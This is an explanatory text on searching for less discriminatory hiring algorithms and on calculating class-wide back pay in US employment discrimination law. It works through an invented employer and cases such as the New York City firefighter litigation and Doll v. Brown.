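A correction doesn't always reduce accuracy, because many models can predict equally well and still select different people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. Black and colleagues give an example with ten people in which the best possible model gets one person wrong. Ten different models could achieve this, each wrong about a different person. With 1,500 applicants and hundreds of errors, there are far more ways to distribute the errors, and some leave a smaller gap between groups.

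A developer can get different models by retraining with another random starting point. A developer who chooses among them only by accuracy may not choose the fairest. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that a model picked at random from a set with nearly equal accuracy may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in the set.

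Black and colleagues conclude that the law should require companies to search for a *less discriminatory alternative*, a model that serves the same purpose about as well with less disparate impact. They argue that a model can't be a business necessity if the company could have found an equally accurate and fairer one with reasonable effort. Before a plaintiff has to produce an alternative, they say, the employer should therefore have to show that it searched for one. They cite *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that a practice is necessary only if no acceptable alternative would serve the purpose with less racial impact.

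Their practical argument is that developers already compare many versions for accuracy and can record the disparity for each one at little extra cost, while rejected applicants usually have neither the data nor the computing power to do this. They consider a search reasonable if it uses methods that research has shown to work and includes any improvement whose benefit covers its cost. They also think the company should spend more when the disparity is severe, and should not be allowed to keep a bad model just because it has already paid for it.

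No court had addressed such a duty when they wrote, and the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion goes the other way.

Black and colleagues claim that a less discriminatory algorithm "almost always" exists. There is good evidence that searches can succeed. In a study they cite of a criminal-risk tool, Coston and colleagues found models within 1% of the original's accuracy that reduced the racial gap in selection rates by over 10%. Black and colleagues also cite the vendor FairPlay, which found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300, though they accept that the reduction may be small. An accurate model leaves few errors to redistribute, nobody knows beforehand which change will help most, and searching takes resources.

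### How to search for an alternative

The invented employer could search in six steps:

1. **Define the business purpose.** Write down what a good hire should achieve and how to measure it.
2. **Fix the tolerated loss, ε.** Decide how much accuracy a candidate model may lose and still count as equally good.
3. **Generate candidates.** Vary the features, target, data, model type and random starting point.
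4. **Compare them on held-out data.** Measure accuracy and selection rates on people whose records played no part in training.
5. **Choose.** Take the model with the smallest gap among those within ε, after checking that it does not widen a gap for another group.
6. **Document.** Record every candidate, its results, and the reasons for stopping and for the final choice.

The employer should choose the tolerance ε before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could set ε to exclude a model it dislikes. Black and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if the organization would regard them as interchangeable in practice. The independent monitor of the lender Upstart instead based ε on the uncertainty in the lender's own performance measure. Uncertainty is a useful guide but a poor rule on its own, because a small test does not justify accepting a worse model. At 75% accuracy, the standard error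 is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 test cases and 4.3 points with 100.

Held-out data are also incomplete, because an employer usually observes job performance only for the people it hires. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test for this situation, which checks whether the data are strong enough to reject the hypothesis that a less discriminatory alternative does not exist.

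A search could go on forever, so the employer also needs a rule for stopping. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, propose that it stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ *c*/*b*,

where *c* is the cost of training a model and *b* is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If training costs $200 and the employer values each percentage point at $10,000, it stops once the next model should reduce the gap by no more than 0.02 points. The employer doesn't know the expected reduction, so their algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that holds with high probability. A company could show this result to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

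In tests on public credit and housing datasets, the gain per new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases it was tiny after fewer than 10. This is expected, because the 61st random draw has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. The calculation covers only random retraining, so it is consistent with FairPlay's success with 300 searches. An employer that gains little from further retraining can still change the features or the target.

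### Why a gain may not last

A model can look fairer on the available data without being fairer to future applicants. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows this with a deliberately absurd rule that accepts everyone in the development data who turned out well, and everyone in the data collected after the system went into use. The rule is perfectly accurate on the development data and has no gap in acceptance rates between groups on the later data, but it is useless for anyone new. Very flexible models can do something similar by memorizing their training data.

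Lawsuits make this harder, because a plaintiff may have seen all the data, leaving none for an independent test. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by how well it can reasonably be expected to perform in future. A court might doubt a complex neural network that beats a simple model only on known cases. Laufer and colleagues would judge an employer's past conduct on the data it had before using the model. The best forecast for correcting future decisions also uses the later data.

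Their mathematical result concerns the common defense that accuracy requires a gap. They measure a model's utility as the share of suitable applicants it accepts, minus λ times the share of unsuitable applicants it accepts. Here λ is the relative cost of accepting unsuitable people, not the weight on a fairness penalty. If group A has the larger share of suitable people, a selection rule with no gap and at least the same utility exists whenever the original model's utility is no higher than

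*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*<sub>A</sub>/*n*<sub>+</sub>, λ*n*<sub>B</sub>/*n*<sub>−</sub>) × (*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>).

Here, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the group sizes, *n*<sub>+</sub> and *n*<sub>−</sub> are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable people, and *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the shares of suitable people in each group.

Suppose 40% of the invented employer's 1,000 applicants in group A and 30% of its 500 in group B are suitable, and λ is 1. A perfect model would select at those rates. Accepting 50 unsuitable people from group B would bring both rates to 40% and reduce utility by 50/950, or 0.053, so *U*\* is 0.947. A more realistic model that accepts 70% of suitable people and 30% of unsuitable ones has a utility of only 0.40. This is below *U*\*, so a gap is not mathematically unavoidable.

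This refutes the claim that the employer's gap is unavoidable, but it doesn't give the employer a better model. The calculation assumes that someone already knows which applicants are suitable, and there may be no model trained on ordinary application data that comes close to the ideal rule.

An employer that only has to find a meaningfully fairer rule can't use computational difficulty as an excuse. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any fairer rule with the same utility exists is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case in a practical time. But they also prove that an efficient method can get as close as desired to the least discriminatory rule if it has full information about the population.

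They then tested simple searches on two public datasets. The Adult data concern whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and the German Credit data concern creditworthiness. For each method, they trained 10,000 models, either on random resamples of the training data or with different random starting points. They repeatedly drew up to 100 of these, chose the one with the smallest gap on an evaluation set, and measured it on a separate test set. These are the results for the Adult data, compared with the average model drawn:

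| Model and search method | Change in gap, percentage points | Change in utility | How often the chosen model also had the smallest gap on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new starting points | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, resampling | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

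Every method reduced the gap on new data, and with random forests utility also rose. On the German Credit data, where the sample was much smaller and the initial gap was small, no method reduced the gap significantly. The chosen model had the smallest gap on the test set in at most 1.75% of runs, hardly better than picking one of 100 models at random.

A gain shrinks on new data because the search partly selects for favorable measurement error. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 12 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 2.4 points. The lowest of the 100 measurements will typically be about 2.5 standard errors too low, so the "best" model will appear to have a gap of only 6 points. The effect is smaller in practice because models tested on the same people share much of their error. The employer still needs a final test set that it didn't use to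 choose the model.

This also matters when a plaintiff uses the record of a company's search against it, as Black and colleagues would allow. In reply to similar proposals, Laufer and colleagues argue that a company searching honestly will often reject a model that later turns out to be the least discriminatory. It would be fair to judge the company's decision by what its measurements showed at the time.

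### What an outside auditor needs

Someone suing an employer usually has to search for a less discriminatory alternative from outside the company. Chien and colleagues call the lack of efficient search methods a serious problem for civil rights cases. In one case they discuss, homeowners allege that State Farm's algorithms subjected Black policyholders' claims to extra scrutiny, and they ask in their complaint whether equally valid methods would have less discriminatory impact. Building a rival system to find out might require computing power and data that only the company has.

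Cen and colleagues propose training small models to estimate what a large one could achieve. The claimant trains the small models with different fairness penalties and plots each one's prediction loss against its gap. The lower edge of these points approximates the *Pareto frontier*, the lowest achievable loss for each size of gap. If the company's model is far from the frontier for models of its size, a fairer model with the same loss should exist.

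Their main result is a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts how the frontier moves as models and datasets grow. Under their assumptions, the frontier keeps its shape and shifts downward by an amount that depends on the number of model parameters and training examples. A claimant can fit the formula to small models and then use it to predict the frontier for the contested model. The formula has seven constants, so as few as seven small models could be enough. The claimant would also need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the contested model and its training set, but the company could keep the model itself secret.

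Researchers tested the formula on 10,000 artificial records with 20 numerical features and two groups. They trained models three times at each of 100 penalty weights and compared several model sizes. The predicted curves matched the measured ones well but not perfectly.

This approach is promising, but a claimant would struggle to win a case with seven models. The experiment used far more, and it varied the size of the model but not the amount of data. Different sets of constants also fitted the same points, so the company's expert could dispute the extrapolation. The theory also allows a model to use group membership as an input, so the frontier could include models that a US employer probably couldn't lawfully use. Cen and colleagues suggest that even if a court doesn't accept the estimate as proof, the estimate could support a request for more data or access to the model.

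### Choosing among three candidate models

Suppose all 1,500 of the invented employer's applicants took a work-sample test, and 450 passed. No model used the test results in training. The employer reruns the applications through its old model and three candidate models, each of which selects 390 people. Accuracy is the share of the 1,500 applicants whom a model classifies correctly. A decision "flips" if it differs from the old model's.

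| Model | Selected from A and B | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Flipped decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 300 and 90 | 76.0% | 0.60 | – |
| Model 1: ignores breaks in employment | 285 and 105 | 76.1% | 0.74 | 100 |
| Model 2: also has a light fairness penalty | 268 and 122 | 75.3% | 0.91 | 140 |
| Model 3: has a heavy fairness penalty | 260 and 130 | 74.0% | 1.00 | 170 |

Model 2 selects 32 more people from group B but flips 140 decisions, with 70 people gaining a place and 70 losing one. Some of these changes replace one person with another from the same group. Of the flipped decisions, 75 go from right to wrong and 65 from wrong to right. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √140, or 12, so the difference of 10 does not show that Model 2 is less accurate. In Model 3, 100 decisions become wrong and 70 become right, and chance is a less likely explanation for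 a difference of 30.

Suppose the employer had set ε at 1 percentage point. Models 1 and 2 qualify, but Model 3 doesn't.

An employer that wants the least legal risk from its choice of training method can defend choosing Model 1. This model drops an unhelpful feature for everyone and loses no accuracy, which should also satisfy people who favor correcting the process. But the remaining gap of 7.5 points is about 3 standard errors, so group B would still have evidence of a disparity. A plaintiff could present Model 2 as an equally effective alternative. The employer could answer that, under the Justice Department's 2026 opinion, any reasonable doubt about Model 2's effectiveness counts in the employer's favor. That answer would be weaker in a court that follows the usual reading of Title VII.

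The employer can defend Model 2 by showing that it set the purpose and the tolerance in advance and confirmed the result on fresh applicants. The gap falls to 2.4 points, about 1 standard error. The penalty is the weak point, because a court might treat it as adjusting scores by group. A search that varied the features and starting points might find a similar model without that problem. The choice of ε also matters, because Model 2 would have failed if ε had been half a point.

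Someone who puts equal outcomes first can defend Model 3, even though the employer would select 225 people who passed the work-sample test instead of 240. A US employer would have trouble defending it, especially when Model 2 closes most of the gap while selecting more people who passed.

The employer cannot use any of these models to determine whom to compensate. Model 2 selects 40 people from group B whom the old model rejected, while Model 1 selects 25, and the two lists may have few people in common. Another equally accurate model would produce a different list.

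## Calculating what a group lost: the shortfall method

The hypothetical employer can work out how much group B lost without knowing which of its members lost it. It estimates how many more people from group B it would have hired without the discrimination, a number called the *shortfall*, then multiplies the shortfall by the average loss per missing hire. American judges have long used this method when an employer's records show that a group lost jobs but not which members would have been hired.

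### The back-pay rule

*Back pay* is the earnings a person lost because of discrimination, less what they earned or could have earned elsewhere. Under Title VII's remedies section, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-5(g), a court that finds unlawful discrimination may order an employer to hire people "with or without back pay". Back pay can't begin more than two years before someone filed a charge with the EEOC. A separate, shorter deadline limits which rejections a charge can challenge. In a class action, members who never filed a charge can still receive back pay.

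In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court took away most of the freedom to refuse back pay that the word "may" seems to give judges. A judge who has found discrimination may deny back pay only for a reason that, if every court applied it, would still let Title VII end discrimination and make its victims whole. *Make-whole relief* puts people where they would have been without the discrimination. An employer's good faith is therefore not enough to avoid back pay, because a rejected applicant loses the same wages whatever the employer intended. Back pay is still not automatic, as the Court confirmed in *Ford Motor Co. v. EEOC* (1982).

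A 1991 law, described in a note in the EEOC's *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964* (2023), allows compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII only for intentional discrimination. If group B proves only disparate impact, it can recover lost pay and benefits with interest, but nothing for the distress of being turned away.

### Deriving the shortfall

Hughes, Jennings and colleagues (1982), in *Back Pay in Employment Discrimination Cases*, describe a formula from *Hameed*, a 1980 appeals court decision about a union's apprenticeships:

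shortfall = (group's applicants / all applicants) × places filled − group members chosen.

In 1969, 10 Black and 40 white applicants competed for 15 places, and the union gave all 15 to white applicants. The shortfall was 10/50 × 15 − 0 = 3.

For the invented employer, the formula gives a shortfall of 500/1,500 × 390 − 90 = 40. The pooled hiring rate gives the same answer, since 26% of 500 is 130. If the analyst uses group A's rate of 30% instead, group B should have had 150 hires and the shortfall is 60. With an average net loss of $30,000, the employer owes $1.2 million for a shortfall of 40 and $1.8 million for a shortfall of 60.

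The first figure makes sense if the number of jobs was fixed. The employer had 390 jobs and would have needed 450 to hire both groups at 30%. Group A's rate was as high as 30% partly because group B's was so low. Paying for 60 hires would compensate group B for 20 jobs that never existed. The higher figure makes sense if the employer had no such limit, for example if it would have hired everyone who met its standard.

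Both figures hold only if the groups were equally qualified. In the earlier example, a license requirement explained 25 of the 40 missing hires. That would reduce the shortfall to 15 and the total to $450,000, but only if the employer could prove that the job needed the license.

Chance also affects the amount more than the finding. The gap between 30% and 18% is far too large to be luck, but the shortfall has a standard error of about 7.5 hires. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 25 to 55 hires, or $750,000 to $1.65 million. Courts generally use the central estimate.

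### From missing hires to money

The $30,000 needs a calculation of its own. Suppose the missing hires would have started two years ago on average, at $45,000 a year.

| Step | Change | Loss per missing hire |
|---|---|---|
| Two years' pay | | $90,000 |
| Raises and promotions | +$5,000 | $95,000 |
| Attrition: the average hire stays for 80% of the period | −$19,000 | $76,000 |
| Other earnings over the same 80% | −$50,000 | $26,000 |
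| Benefits | +$2,800 | $28,800 |
| Interest | +$1,200 | $30,000 |

The start date is the day the person would have begun work, which may be months after the rejection. Setting it six months earlier would add about $7,500 per hire, or $300,000 for 40 hires.

The comparison earnings come from payroll records for the people the employer hired. Promotions are more speculative. Hughes and colleagues found that some courts estimated the raises a person would have earned, while others refused to guess.

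Errors in the attrition step can go unnoticed. In this example, a rejected applicant earned $62,500 elsewhere over the two years, and the table deducts only the 80% that overlaps with the lost job. It leaves out the other 20% because someone who would have left the employer anyway would have earned that money even if hired. Deducting all $62,500 from $76,000 would leave $13,500 before benefits and interest, about half the correct amount.

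Another mistake is to deduct too many people's earnings. The employer rejected 410 people from group B, but the total covers only 40 jobs, so it should deduct what 40 people earned elsewhere. In *EEOC v. Chicago Miniature Lamp Works*, Judge Shadur (1987) addressed this problem for 700 missing hires and a $6 million fund, or about $8,570 per job. Suppose the typical claimant had earned $4,000 elsewhere. If the 700 victims were known, each would receive $4,570 and the company would pay $3.2 million. Shadur concluded that it should pay the same when nobody could identify them. Under the EEOC's method, the company would have owed the full $6 million. An appeals court overturned the finding of discrimination in 1991 because of the statistical proof of liability, not this arithmetic.

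Benefits can include pension contributions, paid vacation, sick pay and profit-sharing. Interest compensates workers for the years the employer had use of the money. The table omits tax because its treatment is less settled. Back pay is taxable, and receiving several years' pay at once can put someone in a higher bracket. One federal appeals court refused an additional payment to cover the extra tax in *Dashnaw v. Peña* (1994), but another approved one in *Eshelman v. Agere Systems* (2009).

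### The New York City firefighter case

In 2007, the United States sued New York City over two written exams for hiring firefighters: Exam 7029, which the city began using in 1999, and Exam 2043, which it began using in 2002. The Vulcan Society, an organization of Black firefighters, joined the case. The city rejected applicants who failed the written exam and gave those who passed a physical test. It then ranked them, largely by their combined scores on the two tests, and worked down the list, checking candidates' backgrounds and health before hiring them.

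Judge Garaufis (2012) sets out the figures in *United States v. City of New York*. The last two columns show how many more people from each group would have been considered, and then hired, without the disparities.

| Exam and group | Pass rate divided by white pass rate | Missing candidates | Missing hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7029, Black | 0.670 | 519 | 114 |
| 7029, Hispanic | 0.853 | 282 | 62 |
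| 2043, Black | 0.877 | 260 | 72 |
| 2043, Hispanic | 0.955 | 157 | 45 |
| Total | | 1,218 | 293 |

Three of the four ratios are above 0.8, and the city argued that the court should use the four-fifths rule instead of significance tests. Judge Garaufis rejected the argument in 2009. The gaps in pass rates ranged from 10.5 to 33.9 standard errors, and the city had not shown that the exams measured what the job required.

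Bernard Siskin, the government's statistician, calculated the shortfall in two steps. The pass rates on Exam 7029, inferred from the figures, were about 90% for white candidates and 60% for Black candidates. If Black candidates had passed at the same rate as white candidates, another 519 would have passed. He then assumed that these 519 would have got through the remaining stages as often as those who did pass, which gives a shortfall of 114 hires.

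Siskin therefore used the higher group's rate for the exam, not a pooled rate. This suits a pass mark, because one person passing doesn't stop another from passing. The city also went through the whole Exam 7029 list, so additional passers would not necessarily have displaced anyone. It never reached the end of the Exam 2043 list, so a candidate could miss out on the job because of a low rank, and the figures for that exam include 70 hires lost this way.

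A low rank could also delay hiring. Siskin estimated that the city hired 249 Black and Hispanic firefighters late, by about three to four months on average.

The city raised several objections to these numbers:

- **Missing data.** Siskin had left out the last class hired from the Exam 2043 list, in January 2008. Including it would have lowered the shortfall by only five, and the city had waited a year and a half to disclose the data.
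- **Dropping out.** The city said that Black and Hispanic candidates abandoned the process more often. Its evidence was that people with low ranks did so, and the invalid exams had helped to produce those ranks.
- **Favoritism.** The city claimed that the estimate assumed better treatment for Black and Hispanic candidates than for white ones. Even with the missing hires added, the success rates for Exam 2043 would have been 11.84% for Black candidates, 10.83% for Hispanic candidates and 15.20% for white candidates.

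The second objection is the most useful for later cases. Groups may really differ in how often their members drop out, but an employer can't prove that they do with data that its own discrimination has shaped.

To estimate the earnings lost on 293 hires, Siskin divided them among the fire academy's classes in proportion to class size. Siskin then took the average earnings of the firefighters in each class through 2010 and reduced them for attrition. Members of the first class, from February 2001, had earned $755,876 on average, or $658,004 after the reduction. The four missing Black hires assigned to that class therefore lost $2,632,016. Across all classes, the missing hires lost $125,553,442 and the delayed hires lost $3,143,361, for a total of $128,696,803.

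That total made no deduction for other earnings. Siskin had estimated those earnings from census data on young Black and Hispanic men with some college education in the New York area. The city's expert proposed a higher figure, based on pay in other city jobs. Garaufis adopted neither estimate. He required evidence about each claimant and put the burden of proof on the city. Claimants also had to show what they had spent on health insurance or medical care, because the premiums the city had saved might differ from the claimants' actual losses. Garaufis warned that the deductions could reduce the total substantially.

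The parties then argued over when a typical missing hire would have started. The city wanted to use the median hire date for each exam. The government wanted to weight each class's earnings by the number of missing hires in it. Suppose three people would have joined a class whose members have each earned $100,000 since, and seven would have joined a later class whose members have each earned $60,000. The weighted average is $72,000 per person, or $720,000 for the group. The median hire is in the later class, so the median method gives $60,000 per person and leaves out $120,000 of the group's total.

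In June 2012, Garaufis chose the weighted average, which matched how Siskin had calculated the total. The government put the difference at $8 million, which is consistent with the class figures. Using the earnings of the two median classes for all 293 missing hires gives $117.4 million instead of $125.6 million, and about $6 million of the difference comes from Exam 2043. Garaufis also ordered interest at the one-year Treasury rate, compounded annually.

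Garaufis had also found that the city intentionally discriminated against Black candidates, which would have let them seek damages for distress. An appeals court sent that claim back for trial in 2013. In March 2014, the city agreed to settle for about $98 million. That amount can't be compared directly with the $128.7 million, which excluded interest and most benefits and did not subtract other earnings.

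Delay made the case expensive. In 2000, an audit by the city's own Equal Employment Practices Commission found the gap in pass rates on Exam 7029, but the city did not act on it. By the end of 2010, lost pay had reached more than $650,000 for each missing hire from the first class.

### Class-wide formulas from older cases

The shortfall method works best when people lost similar jobs. Many older cases involved workers who had jobs but couldn't move to better ones. *Pettway v. American Cast Iron Pipe Company* (Judge Tuttle, 1974) concerned an Alabama manufacturer that had formally reserved some jobs for white workers until 1961. It later required tests for promotion without showing that they related to the work. The trial judge denied back pay, partly because the company had acted in good faith. The appeals court reversed that decision a year before *Albemarle*.

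Tuttle recognized that nobody could reconstruct which promotions each worker would have sought and won, and warned of a "quagmire of hypothetical judgments". The opinion adopted two principles that courts still quote: a back-pay calculation does not require "unrealistic exactitude", and a court should resolve doubts about what a worker would have earned against the employer that discriminated.

A court can still work out each person's loss when the group is small, the period is short or the discrimination is simple in form. For larger cases, Tuttle and Hughes and colleagues describe several formulas, which the table compares with the shortfall method.

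| Formula | How it measures the loss | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Average pay in the jobs closed to the group, minus each person's pay | Simple, and needs only pay records | Assumes that everyone would have reached an average job |
| Test period | The pay rate each person reaches once the jobs are open, applied to past years, minus past pay | Reflects each person's own choices and abilities | Misses people who have left, and old harm may linger |
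| Representative employee | Earnings of similar employees outside the group, minus each person's earnings | Based on real careers | Needs a group that is truly comparable |
| Shortfall | Missing hires or promotions, times the net loss for each | Limits the total to jobs that existed | Doesn't identify the victims |

Tuttle thought that comparing workers with a similar group that had not suffered discrimination had "more basis in reality" than trying to reconstruct every career. In a case against Detroit Edison, a court averaged the pay of skilled trades from which the company had largely excluded Black workers. In a case brought by 54 women at Colgate-Palmolive, the judges used a 12-week test period in 1970, soon after a court had opened every job to the women. They rejected the average male wage as a benchmark because it assumed that women would have chosen the heaviest work as often as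 men did.

In *Kyriazi v. Western Electric* (1979), a sex discrimination case with about 10,000 class members, the court rejected such shortcuts as a "mathematical blender" and appointed three special masters to reconstruct individual careers. This approach accounts for each person's history, but it costs far more and still relies on guesses about promotions that never happened.

A formula must also measure the wrong the claimants proved. In *McClain v. Lufkin Industries, Inc*, Judge Jones (2008) reviewed an award of more than $3.4 million to Black workers at a Texas manufacturer. An expert had found that they received 127 fewer hourly promotions and about nine fewer salaried ones than expected. But the expert estimated lost pay from average wage gaps between Black workers and others. Those gaps also reflected the company's initial job assignments, and the court had thrown out the claim about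 those assignments because nobody had properly raised it with the EEOC.

The appeals court approved a class-wide formula for the more than 700 workers but rejected basing it on the wage gaps. It said that approach would have paid almost every worker the full value of a promotion that each had only a chance of getting. The trial court had to recalculate from the lost promotions and the extra pay they carried. For the same reason, the invented employer should base its payment on the 40 missing hires, not on any difference in average income between groups A and B.

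### Using an AI audit's counterfactual scores

A pooled rate treats all applicants as equally likely to be hired. An AI audit could instead run the old applications through a corrected model that gives each person a probability of being hired. The expected number of hires from group B is the sum of its members' probabilities, so

shortfall = sum of group B's probabilities − 90.

The probabilities of all 1,500 applicants must add up to 390, or the calculation will include more or fewer jobs than there were. Unlike a pooled rate, this method can allow for real differences in qualifications.

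The result depends heavily on which model is treated as the corrected one. The three candidate models from the earlier comparison would select 105, 122 and 130 people from group B, which implies shortfalls of 15, 32 and 40 people and total losses of $450,000, $960,000 and $1.2 million. The employer will prefer the first model and the claimants the third. Accuracy is not a basis for choosing between the first two, because the test did not show a reliable difference between them.

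Individual scores also show that a shortfall is a net figure. The first model would select 25 people from group B whom the old model rejected, and reject 10 whom it selected. The difference is 15, but if the new model is right, 25 people lost a job, and hiring the other 10 did not compensate them. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Connecticut v. Teal* favors counting all 25, which would raise the total to $750,000. However, any two models disagree about some borderline applicants, so part of the 25 may be noise.

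A model that corrects only the screening stage estimates how many people would become candidates, so the shortfall in hires also depends on the hiring rate assumed for them. Suppose the correction lets another 100 people from group B past the cutoff. If managers hired them at 45%, the same rate as group B's other candidates, the shortfall would be 45 hires. If all 900 resulting candidates instead had an equal chance at the 390 jobs, the shortfall would be 40.

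None of these court decisions involved AI scores, but the judges' treatment of statistical evidence suggests what a court could ask:

1. **Are the records complete?** In the Lufkin case, the company's database of job bids, prepared for the lawsuit, lacked more than half of the promotions. The court let the workers' expert estimate who had been eligible instead. An employer that failed to keep its logs may have to accept a similar reconstruction.
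2. **Could discrimination have shaped the inputs?** New York's expert treated a later firefighter exam as a fair measure of ability, but Garaufis had already found that it was not job-related either. A corrected model trained on biased managers' ratings would have the same flaw.
3. **Does the model predict real hires?** The auditor could test it on a hiring round that nobody disputes and compare the predicted and actual numbers for each group.
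4. **What did the auditor leave out?** Jones noted that a statistical analysis can prove discrimination without including every measurable variable. The auditor should still show how much the total changes when a plausible missing variable goes in.
5. **How much do equally good models disagree?** The auditor should report the full range and explain the choice within it. The other side should be able to rerun the calculation.

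If the range is 15 to 40 hires, claimants will argue that the court should resolve the doubt against the employer. That argument is strong when the employer destroyed the records or used a process nobody can reconstruct. It is weaker when the doubt comes from the auditor's choice of model, because Shadur's reason for the rule was that a wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty its own wrong created.

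## Dividing the money among claimants

The hypothetical employer owes group B $1.2 million, the net pay from 40 jobs at $30,000 each. It rejected 410 of the group's members, and nobody knows which 40 would have got the jobs. The employer could hold a hearing for each person and pay the winners in full. It could also split the money into 410 equal shares of about $2,927, or pay people according to the chance of a job each of them lost, so that a strong candidate gets more than a weak one.

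### A hearing for each person

The procedure for hearings comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The government had proved that a national trucking company kept minority workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The Court held that the government did not also have to prove that each worker was a victim. Instead, courts should presume that anyone who had applied without success was entitled to relief, unless the company showed a lawful reason for rejecting that person. The Court reasoned that a proven policy makes it more likely that any single rejection followed from it, and that the employer holds the records. People who had never applied could also claim, but they first had to prove that they deserved the same treatment as applicants.

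Lower courts also use these hearings for back pay, and the winners usually get full awards, as Schachter explains in *Individualizing Back Pay Relief in Title VII Class Actions* (1992). In *Kyriazi*, the sex discrimination case against Western Electric, the company proposed that if three women should have been considered for one promotion, each should get a third of its value. The court gave each woman the full value.

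Full awards can therefore total more than the group's loss. If the hypothetical employer could justify only 290 of its 410 rejections, it would pay $3.6 million to 120 people, even though the group lost only 40 jobs. The *Teamsters* presumption suits an employer that shut a group out almost entirely, but it fits this case badly because a fair process would still have rejected 370 of the 410 applicants.

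Hearings are also slow. Each one in *Kyriazi* took two or three hours, after up to two days of preparation. The special masters the court appointed to hear the claims produced 108 final judgments in about half a year, and the parties then settled the rest. At that pace, the 410 claims in our example would take nearly two years. In a case against Shop Rite Foods, the plaintiffs' lawyers spent over 600 hours establishing which of 24 people should get back pay, or about 25 hours per person. At $400 an hour, that would cost $10,000 per person, which is a third of a full award in our example and more than three times an equal share.

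### Should everyone who wins get the full amount?

Schachter thinks that, in most cases, claimants who sue together over one promotion should each get as much as they would have in separate suits. Title VII protects individuals, as the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal*, so each discriminatory rejection is a separate injury. If ten people sued separately over one promotion, the employer couldn't defeat any of the suits by pointing out that only one person could have been promoted.

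The second part of the argument is about deterrence. Suppose ten women and ten men apply for four jobs. A shared fund limits the employer's liability to the two jobs that women would have been expected to get, whether the employer discriminated against two women or all ten.

*Dougherty v. Barry* (1989) contains the best reply to the first part. Eight white firefighters in Washington, D.C., had sued over two promotions, and the trial judge compensated all eight as if each would certainly have been promoted. The appeals court objected that this left them better off than they would have been without discrimination, and favored dividing the value of the two promotions among them. *Teal* settles whether a person can complain about a discriminatory step, but not how much they lost because of it.

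The deterrence argument is stronger. Many employers that discriminate are never sued, so paying only the actual loss in the cases that reach court may not deter them. But Congress has ruled out punitive damages for disparate impact, and paying 120 people for 40 jobs would amount to a penalty.

Courts also object to the guesswork that Tuttle warned about in *Pettway*, especially when managers promoted people without fixed standards. In *Segar v. Smith*, Black agents at the Drug Enforcement Administration faced discrimination in assignments, evaluations and promotions. An appeals court allowed a class-wide award for the more senior agents because individual hearings would have denied relief to most of them.

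Schachter accepts a shared fund in such cases, and also when hearings would overwhelm the court. When that point is reached is a matter of judgment. The insurer State Farm argued that hearings for women it had turned away from sales jobs would take 7,000 consecutive days, or more than 19 years. The court rejected its proposal to pay for 214 jobs and divide the money among an expected 1,000 women, and ordered hearings instead.

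### Equal shares

Equal, or *pro rata*, shares are much cheaper. Once the employer has agreed on a total and found the claimants, it can pay them within months, and it knows its maximum cost from the start.

The appeals court in *Hameed*, the apprenticeship case that supplied the shortfall formula, told the trial court to divide the value of 45 missing places among the rejected Black applicants, but to give nobody more than their actual damages. That limit matters when few people claim. If 200 of the 410 claim, each gets $6,000. If only 30 claim, an equal split would give each $40,000, but the limit reduces this to $30,000 and the employer keeps the remaining $300,000.

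Equal shares ignore everything known about the claimants. When all 410 claim, the 40 people who would have got jobs receive less than a tenth of what they lost. About 90% of the money goes to people who would have been rejected even in a fair process, and someone who narrowly missed a job gets the same amount as someone who had almost no chance of one.

### Paying for a lost chance

The money may not be a windfall if the injury is the loss of a chance, since all 410 may have lost one. Posner (1996) proposed treating the injury this way in *Doll v. Brown*, writing for the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Charles Doll, an electrician at a veterans' hospital, had lost his larynx to cancer. His superiors unlawfully refused to consider him for foreman and promoted Dennis Stein, who was already second in charge. The trial judge awarded Doll $61,508, the full difference in pay, although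 Stein might well have won a fair contest.

Posner compared Doll's lost chance of becoming foreman to a patient's lost chance of surviving a cancer that a doctor failed to diagnose. If the patient had a 25% chance of survival, the doctor should pay 25% of the damages, and if the chance was 75%, the doctor should pay 75%, even though the patient would probably have lived. By the same reasoning, a 20% chance of becoming foreman would entitle Doll to about $12,300. Posner admitted that the right percentage was hard to know, but pointed out that juries already divide blame for accidents by percentages. Neither side had argued for this approach, so the court only recommended it for consideration.

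In one of Posner's examples, five people apply for a job, and the employer discriminates against four equally qualified applicants and hires the fifth. Posner would give each of the four 25% of the job's value. That is correct only if the fifth person would have had no chance in a fair contest. If all five were equally qualified, each would have had a 20% chance.

For the invented employer, suppose the application records support these estimates:

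| Rejected candidates in group B | Number | Chance of a job | Expected jobs | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 35% | 21 | $10,500 |
| Middling | 150 | 10% | 15 | $3,000 |
| Weak | 200 | 2% | 4 | $600 |
| Total | 410 | | 40 | $1.2 million in all |

On these figures, about 22% of the money would reach people who would have been hired, compared with 10% under equal shares. Most of the fund would still go to others, and the strongest candidates would receive only about a third of a full award. Posner would also require claimants to have had a minimum chance of being hired, to keep out speculative claims. The 200 weak candidates might then get nothing.

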